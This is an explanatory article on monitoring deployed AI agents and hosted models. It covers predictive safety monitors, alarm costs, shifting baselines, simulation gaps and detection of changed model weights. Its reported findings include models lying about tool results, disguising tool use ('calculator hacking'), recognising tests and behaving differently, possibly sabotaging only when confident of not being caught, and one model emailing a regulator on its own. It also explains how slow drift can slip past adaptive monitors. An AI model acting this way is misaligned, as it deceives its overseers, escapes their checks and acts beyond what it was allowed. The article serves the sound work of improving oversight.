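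In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) report a monitor that detects 94.7% of safety violations with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. At each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Together these determine a risk level. From 285 runs, they learned how agents typically move between levels on each type of task. The monitor uses this to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if it is too high.

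Both percentages count whole runs, not steps. In the test, the monitor caught 36 of 38 runs with a violation and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. With so few runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

The type of task may account for most of this success. Across all 357 runs in the study, 180 of the 200 data-handling and communication runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every data-handling and communication task, without looking at the agent's behavior, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The labels are also rough because they depend on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after reading sensitive data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed everything sensitive from it.

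More than half of these runs contained a violation, but violations are hopefully rare in deployment. If 10 of 100,000 cases were bad, the published rates would give about 9 true alarms and 11,800 false ones. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each would take over 980 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its monitor estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold. In driving simulations, it warned of every violation. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned of one violation 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised false alarms in 100% of the safe tests. The false-positive rate was 75% at 0.5 and zero at 0.3. At 0.3, the warning time for the same violation fell to 12.57 seconds, and in another scenario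 it shrank to a hundredth of a second. The safe drives covered only six scenarios, so the absence of false alarms does not establish a rate low enough for monitoring rare events.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also show that automatic responses to alarms can keep an agent from completing its task. A household agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 41% of tests and completed its task in 59%. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever predicted safety was below 0.9, unsafe behavior fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10%. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe behavior was 14% and completion was 48%. A milder response makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it also lets more unsafe behavior through.

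Both monitors use a model of how the agent usually behaves to predict danger, not to flag departures from that behavior. They can raise an alarm over a typical action if it typically leads to trouble, and they ignore a very unusual one if it stays far from any state that somebody has defined as unsafe. Neither would flag a refund without a photo unless somebody had listed that as a violation. Their results are therefore some evidence about the burden of alarms, but very little about how well deviation from a reference would detect bad behavior.

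### Reviewing the alarms

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a thousand alarms is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even if they had time to investigate each one. He also mentions old advice to defeat burglar alarms during the day, when the staff have become used to false alarms. Unnecessary reviews therefore take up time and also make detection worse.

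One solution is to vary the amount of review with the stakes. If one alarm in 1,250 is real and a review costs $5, the shop spends $6,250 for each bad case it finds. That is worth spending to stop a wrong transfer of $50,000, but not to stop a mistake over a $12 mug. Partnership on AI recommends considering the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

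AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, instead sorts alarms by type, sending performance problems to automated investigation, unusual behavior to human review, and security issues to immediate escalation. It presents no test of this arrangement. Most alarms from a reference monitor would go to human reviewers, so the shop would still have to rank them by what the agent was about to do.

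For the refund agent, an alarm should also give the reviewer the complaint, the action the agent took, and the actions that were likely under the reference, with their probabilities, alongside the score. If the score has accumulated over many claims, the reviewer should start with the steps that contributed most to it. With CUSUM, the last time the score was at zero is an estimate of when the change began. The reviewer can compare that date with the dates of updates to the model, tools and instructions, as AWS advises for anomalies in general.

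The reference itself may have changed, especially if it is a model that another company hosts. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of examples with human scores and has the judge score them again at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old examples, so a shift in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a different version, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a change to the judge's instructions that also distorted the main scores, the monitor identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. The shop could similarly keep a few hundred old complaints and regularly check that the reference still makes the same predictions for them.

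### Baselines that move

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to keep updating the baseline for normal behavior. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then updating it weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents and monitored them with control charts, which flag measurements outside a normal range. Charts with a fixed baseline flagged agents that were legitimately learning from their environment, while charts with an adaptive baseline missed an agent that turned against the group slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

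Suppose the refund agent skips the photo in 1% of claims at launch, and in two more claims out of a hundred each week. The shop compares each week's 500 claims with the week before and restarts its score whenever it updates the baseline. The first week of drift adds about 6.6 to the score on average, less than half of the 13.8 needed for an alarm. Later weeks add even less, because a rise from 19% to 21% is harder to detect than a rise from 1% to 3%. After ten weeks, the agent skips the photo in 21% of claims, and the monitor has probably raised no alarm. If the shop had kept the baseline from launch, the alarm would have come in the second week.

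The adaptive threshold in Melbourne has a similar weakness. Its update rule raises the threshold after every alarm, as if the alarm were false. That is appropriate when the city has emptied, but not when someone is tampering with the counters. Even with this threshold, the best detector took a median of 79 hours to detect a false bias that built up over 30 days, and it failed to detect 26% of such attacks within a week. When an attacker suddenly cut the reported counts by 20%, it took 13 hours and missed 2%.

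A less risky option is to change the baseline only after an alarm. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, where they monitor hosted language models with a fixed set of prompts. They compare each new sample of answers with the same baseline until the accumulated e-values indicate a change. In their tests, most changes triggered an alarm at the next check. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, and was possible because the baseline had not changed.

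The shop could also keep two baselines. It would use a rolling one for daily alarms, so that the Christmas rush doesn't overwhelm the reviewer, and compare the agent once a month with the baseline from launch. The monthly comparison would often show a difference for harmless reasons, such as new products or a revised returns policy. Someone would have to review the reasons and decide whether to accept the new behavior as normal, but they would make one decision a month instead of reviewing hundreds of claims a week.

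## The gap between simulation and deployment

Instead of using the agent's live record as the baseline, the shop could test the refund agent before launch, or run a copy of it in a simulated shop, and use those results. Some of the divergence would then come from the simulation, however well the agent behaves. This is called the sim-to-real gap. A simulated order system may return records that the real one never would, and simulated customers may be more patient than real ones. The agent may also recognize that it is in a simulation and act differently.

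The best measurements of the gap come from OpenAI, which simulated the deployments of several models and compared the results with what the models did after release.

### Forecasts from old conversations

The method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
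2. Let the candidate, the model due for release, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has listed yet.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the candidate's real replies and compare the rates.

This is open-loop replay of a single reply. It forecasts misbehavior before a release and cannot flag or stop a live agent's actions. But the last step resembles a monitor's comparison, with a forecast rate as the reference, so the errors show how much divergence a simulation can cause by itself.

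Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including sexual content, harassment and lying about tool results.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, served as a baseline for the simulation. They covered nine of the categories over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the tests 7 times (54%). Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the tests and so they predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and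 the tests 16 times.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4. The researchers made them by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
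| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Two of these rates roughly tripled. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, but the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. (In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching.)

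In the last two rows, GPT-5.2's old rate was a better predictor than the simulation. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that rates stay the same, and the data did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The researchers finalized these forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but after OpenAI had released the model.

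The shop's record from last month is therefore hard to beat as a baseline while little is changing. A simulation is more useful just before a big change, when that record may no longer apply.

The audit in step 3 matters for monitoring because it looks for misbehavior that nobody has defined. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, and it was fairly common, so the test provides little evidence about how well the audit finds rarer problems.

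### Simulating a model that is already deployed

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and inputs matched those in the real deployment, so any remaining difference beyond chance came from the simulated environment.

Let r(X→Y) be the misbehavior rate when model X replies to conversations from Y's deployment, and r(X) the real rate after X's release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

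r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can cancel out. For example, if old conversations double the measured rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast is correct by luck.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the system that generated the simulated replies and the one that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

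The shop could run the same check by replaying last week's complaints to an unchanged copy of its agent in the simulated shop. If the copy skips the photo more often than the live agent did, and chance can't explain the difference, the simulation is causing it. Similarly, a healthy machine shows a residual when its digital twin is out of date.

### What simulation error does to false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company grades 200,000 replies a week and its simulation forecasts 20 cases of a misbehavior. If chance were the only source of variation, an alarm set at 32 cases would sound by mistake in fewer than 1% of weeks. But if the simulation forecasts only half the true rate, the true average is 40 cases, and the alarm sounds in about nine weeks out of ten even though the model hasn't changed.

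To tolerate a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.5, the company would have to raise the threshold to 68 cases. If the forecast was accurate and the rate then tripled to 60 cases a week, the alarm would sound in only about one week in six. Simulation error therefore leads to either false alarms or missed changes.

The company could instead measure the simulation's error on the current model and correct the forecast for the next model by the same factor. This works only if the error is similar for both models, which may not be the case if the new model uses tools that the old one didn't.

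Even if a simulation were perfect, misbehavior rates in deployment would still vary with ordinary changes in real traffic. Williams and colleagues compared how much each misbehavior rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed when OpenAI moved to the next model. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Changes between deployments were larger only above the 75th percentile. Some of the weekly variation was not random, since OpenAI updated its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and made other adjustments during the deployments.

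A monitor sensitive enough to detect a typical change of model from these rates would therefore also raise false alarms in many ordinary weeks. The researchers suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, which would reduce the error caused by changing inputs. Doing so would not help when the inputs change after the forecast, as in the shop's Christmas rush.

### Rare events

A simulation can only reveal behavior that occurs in its sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

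Finding an unknown behavior takes more data than finding a known one, because the audit may miss a single strange reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. A type that occurs in roughly 0.003% of replies would produce about 20 cases in the roughly 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment, so under this assumption the audit would detect types at least that common. If the refund agent emptied the shop's account once in a million conversations, neither the forecast nor the audit would probably reveal it.

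The researchers propose oversampling risky situations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose refunds above $1,000 make up 1% of claims. The shop could draw half its sample from them and count each failure there as a fiftieth of a case. This needs far fewer simulated claims, but someone has to know beforehand which situations are risky. Old conversations also don't show what an agent might do with a tool it has just received.

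### Simulated tools

A chat model's next reply often depends on little besides the conversation, but an agent's next actions also depend on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original run. Recreating their original state exactly is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent calls a tool, this second model writes the result. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the simulated agent ran on GPT-5.5.

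To measure realism, they gave another model the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. Without aids, the simulated ending passed for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all the aids, the figure was 49.5%, and 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any outage or error
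- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could execute commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

These aids would help the shop too. If the copy looks up the same order as the live agent, the simulator can return the same record. If the copy then checks the warehouse stock, which the live agent never did, the simulator has to find the answer elsewhere or make it up. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a problem for monitoring because a reviewer most needs to trust the runs that differ most.

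The 49.5% figure also depends on the judge, which used the same model as the simulator, GPT-5.4. But the researchers improved the instructions for both in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass than one with a fixed judge. In a more direct check, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex work. The simulated rates of misaligned behavior were similar to the real ones, a match OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars."

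OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Simulated users

Once a closed-loop simulation goes beyond the recorded conversation, another language model usually plays the customer, and the choice of that model affects how well the agent seems to do.

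*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the retail tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends, and kept GPT-4o as the agent while changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A monitor that compared success rates could mistake this difference of almost 9 points for a change in the agent.

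People then played the customers in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39% of conversations with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 31% of such conversations. Part of the second difference may come from selecting tasks the agent had failed five times out of five, since it would probably do a little better on them in any repeat.

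The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, succeeding in 39.4% of conversations compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation predicted their results less well. If the shop started advertising to new groups of customers, its agent's results could therefore drift from the simulated ones even if the agent hadn't changed.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models playing users made the tasks easier than people did. These models gave all the relevant details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained about the agent's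 mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite language, against 15% of people's, and 1% were short, against 29% of people's.

Suppose the shop had used 77.8% as its baseline, but the agent then succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers. With 500 claims a week, chance would typically move the weekly rate by about 2 points. The gap is 14 points, so the alarm would sound every week.

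Better simulated users are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When they instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but the agent's success rates moved further from those with real people. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behavior had the opposite problem. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real people, apparently because they were bad at following the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that if a simulated user leaks information, makes up facts or stops early, the agent is no longer solving the intended problem, even if its score stays the same.

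Replaying real conversations removes the need to invent users, but only for the next reply, and the conversations must still resemble current use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, where they were off by about a factor of three on average. For the six categories most relevant to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, and few people were using agents when it was collected.

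The shop could cancel out much of the effect of unrealistic customers by running the launch version and the current version of its agent against the same simulated customers and comparing the results. The customers' excessive politeness would help both versions, though not necessarily by the same amount. But this compares how the versions behave in a simulation, which may differ from how they behave at work if either version can tell that the customers are fake.

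### When the agent recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it by starting a fresh conversation with GPT-5.2, giving it complete records of its own runs, and asking whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the group of tests. The clues in these tests were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labeled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of runs from the simulated deployment, which starts from real conversations.

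This measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility while working. The researchers therefore also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone might be testing its alignment. They found them in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognize a test without writing it down.

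The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to make a test that models could not recognize as a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the simulated runs with real runs by the institute's staff. On ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated run, and the best was right 62% of the time.

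Models could still recognize a disguised simulation when the task itself was suspicious. In other scenarios, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. When asked, models could tell these runs from real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%.

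Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does not necessarily invalidate a test, because the model would presumably also be suspicious, and behave the same way, if a real user made the same request. This reasoning does not apply when the task is realistic but the environment is not. The institute found no sabotage by the four models it tested, but the researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it will not get caught.

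For some models, a reference recorded in chat would be a poor guide to the same model's behavior with tools. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous situations, such as emptying leftover bleach into a beaker of acid waste. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they only described what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, although every version of a task contained the same information about the danger. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, and the other three showed no measurable change.

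In runs where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, it acted unsafely 24% of the time, compared with 39% in its other runs. Alt concludes that simulations may underestimate how often robots will act unsafely in deployment. But the answer format may explain part of the difference, because models voiced suspicion more often in single answers than when controlling the robot step by step, and single answers were generally safer. Suspicion also didn't always make the model safer. In one run, it mixed bleach with acid after reasoning that the test "probably wants the pour done".

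Making a test more realistic can also change which misbehavior it finds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and tools that another model interacts with. The tested models rated the simulated conversation as more realistic than a real one in 1% to 14% of comparisons. The researchers then had the simulator draft several versions of each step, improve them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continue with the most realistic one. This raised the range to 6–26%.

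Concerning behavior was more common in the realistic versions of the tests than in the cruder ones for three of the four models, and less common for GPT-5.5. In the cruder tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps on its own, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The realistic versions contained fewer blunt provocations, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the cruder tests but went along with harm that was part of routine work in the realistic versions. A reference built from the cruder tests would have predicted the wrong faults for both models.

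### Baselines recorded in tests

Suppose the agent takes a situation for a test with probability q. It skips the photo at rate m₁ when it does and m₀ when it doesn't. The overall rate is

q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀

Suppose the agent skips the photo in 1% of the claims it believes are tests (m₁) and 10% of the claims it believes are real (m₀). If it recognizes 99% of the shop's tests, it skips the photo in about 1.1% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real claims for tests, it skips the photo in about 9.6% of real claims. That is about 5 skipped photos in 500 test claims and about 48 in 500 real claims during the shop's first week of business.

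When the monitor raises an alarm about something the agent has done all along, the reviewer will find no update or changed instruction to explain it. If the reviewer then blames unrealistic tests and adopts the live rate as the new baseline, the alarms will stop but the fault will remain. Reviewers should therefore examine the live cases behind any large divergence in the first days after launch before anyone adjusts the baseline.

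Low rates of misbehavior in tests that a model can recognize are weak evidence for the same reason. In September 2026, Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness, the low rates of misbehavior are little evidence of whether the model is aligned.

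Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem for everyday behavior. But the shop's records probably contain no case in which the agent could have emptied the account unnoticed. Somebody has to invent such a case to find out what the agent would do, and cases of that kind are the ones models still recognized in the institute's most realistic tests.

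## Detecting changes to the deployed model or its instructions

If the reference is a copy of the agent's own model and receives exactly the text that the agent received, it needs no simulated customers or tools. Comparing the two can show very accurately whether the company is still running the model it thinks it is, but not whether the agent behaves well.

Someone may have retrained the deployed model, which changes its weights (parameters), or edited its system prompt. The server may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The sampling code, which uses the model's probabilities to choose each token, may contain a bug. If the shop rents its refund agent's model, any of these could change how the agent handles refunds even if the shop hasn't changed its own software.

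### Recomputing each token

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) get around the randomness of replayed replies by reusing the original random draws. Their main method is called Token-DiFR.

1. Share the seed. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers.
2. Give a trusted copy of the model the original prompt and the finished reply. In a single pass, the copy computes a score for every possible token at every position.
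3. Add the random numbers to the scores. The token with the highest total is the one the deployed model should have chosen.
4. Measure the gap between the total of the expected token and that of the actual token. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.
5. Average the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compare the result with a calibration set of replies from set-ups known to be correct.

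In symbols, if ℓ_i is the copy's score for token i, T the temperature and g_i the random number for that token, then

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

gap = z(expected token) − z(actual token)

Suppose the refund agent is about to write either "photo" or "refund", at a temperature of 1. The trusted copy scores them at 3.0 and 2.0, and the random numbers added to those scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the agent should write "photo". A compressed version of the model might score the two words at 2.8 and 2.3. With the same random numbers, its totals are 3.0 and 3.2, so it writes "refund", and the monitor records a gap of 0.3, the difference between the trusted copy's two totals. Ordinary numerical noise would rarely change the scores enough to do this.

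This is an open-loop comparison of single tokens, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later in the reply. A model can also check a finished text about three to five times as fast as it can write one.

When nothing has changed, over 98% of tokens typically match. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on two models with 8 billion parameters each, compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowered the match rate from about 99% to 92%. A few replies contain enough tokens to make this difference clear. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check. The cache in the third row stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far.

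| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

The scores also stay high at a low false-alarm rate. When the researchers counted only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of unchanged cases, the score for detecting 4-bit compression was 97.7% at 300 tokens and 100% at 1,000. A shop could collect that many tokens from a few complaints. However, the tests used ordinary chat prompts, not an agent's tool calls.

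### When the hardware differs

The weak result for temperature comes from the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues pooled calibration replies from different graphics processors and ways of splitting the work between them, to imitate a company with several kinds of server. Pooling made almost no difference for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it widened the range of normal gaps so much that a small change in temperature fell inside it. When the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the deployed model, the method reliably detected this change within a few thousand tokens.

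Changing the software had a larger effect. On identical set-ups, 99.9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched, but only 95% did when the deployed model ran on a different, legitimate software package. With the compressed cache, which the researchers counted as a fault, 96% matched. No threshold on the match rate could therefore accept the other package and still flag the compressed cache. The researchers left the other package out of their main baseline and concluded that users must decide which differences to accept.

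Averaging over all tokens can hide a rare fault, as with the refund agent's photo step. In another test, the sampling code worked correctly for 99% of tokens and chose at random between the top two for the other 1%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with the pooled baseline, the ordinary average could not detect this bug, but a score that counted only the largest gaps detected it with an AUROC of 100% at 10,000 tokens.

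If the monitor doesn't have the seed, it can measure the probability that the trusted copy assigns to each token. This method requires roughly five to ten times as much text to detect changes such as compression, and a dishonest supplier can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed model until its tokens were, on average, as probable as those of the original. The probability-based detector then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

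Token-DiFR's main limitation is that the monitor needs the model's weights. Companies can use it to check their own servers, and customers can use it for models whose weights are public, but a shop that rents a closed model can't use it.

The researchers tried it as customers of five companies that host the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit compressed version it advertises. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

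### Tracking probabilities from outside

A customer without the weights can compare a service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by sending the single letter "x" again and again and asking for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates for that token. These log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

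S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

Suppose the average log probability of "The" was −1.20 across ten requests last week and −1.50 across ten requests this week, while the average for "It" went from −2.00 to −1.90. The differences are 0.30 and 0.10, so S is 0.20. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain this result. It mixes the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.20, the service has probably changed.

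One token is often enough because retraining or compressing a model usually alters nearly all its weights, which affects its answer to almost any prompt. The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. They retrained some on as little as one example, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to others. The one-token method had an overall AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 87.8% for a method that asks 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares longer replies. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods.

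The method is weakest at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small components added to the model instead of adjusting all its weights. One step of LoRA changed a model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method can also miss changes that only show up after the first token, such as a setting that makes the model end its replies sooner. It only works where the service returns log probabilities, and 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

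Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services every hour for over four months. They compared each day's answers with those of the day before and raised an alarm only if the difference was far outside the service's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None of the changes has an official explanation. Of the four companies the researchers contacted about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The study shows that unexplained shifts are common, but not how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes it missed.

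### Tests that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes without needing token probabilities. The method looks for prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly equally likely, so that numerical noise makes the model's answer vary between them even at temperature 0. A very small change to the model can make one token more likely, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

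To find these prompts, the researchers send a service many very short prompts, three times each, and keep those whose answers differ. They sample five of the prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Each check then needs only three answers per prompt. In tests on altered models, the method achieved an AUROC of 90%, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only text reached 61% at that price.

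They found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched. In a separate run, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these has a public explanation, as the hosting company Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

The monitor from Leshin and colleagues uses the same prompts for every service, so it needs no initial search, but each check takes 800 short requests. An older method in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares large collections of generated text by features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They also explored using it to detect injected instructions that slightly shift the tone of all replies while each reply looks normal by itself.

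There is less evidence about changed instructions than about changed models. The tests of Token-DiFR, log-probability tracking and undecided prompts all altered the model or the way it ran, and none deliberately altered a system prompt. The methods may well detect a new system prompt, because the model processes it before everything else and it should therefore affect the probabilities of most tokens. The older prompts at Cerebras and DeepInfra provide some support for this, though the researchers did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of other differences.

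### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of Anthropic's account. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A second corrupted the output of some servers. The third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. It disrupted the choice of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Users received Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and code with obvious errors.

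Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first problem from August 5 to September 4 and says users' reports helped find the bugs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the faults went unnoticed internally for too long. The published accounts don't describe anyone running the detectors above on the faulty servers, so we can only infer what the detectors would have found.

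Token-DiFR would probably have flagged the two faults in token generation. A correctly working copy of the model would give a Thai character in the middle of an English sentence an extremely low probability, so the gap would be very large. But if the company ran the copy with the same faulty compiler, the copy might have made the same mistakes. A reference for detecting such faults should therefore share the model's weights but run on separately built software, even though that produces more harmless mismatches.

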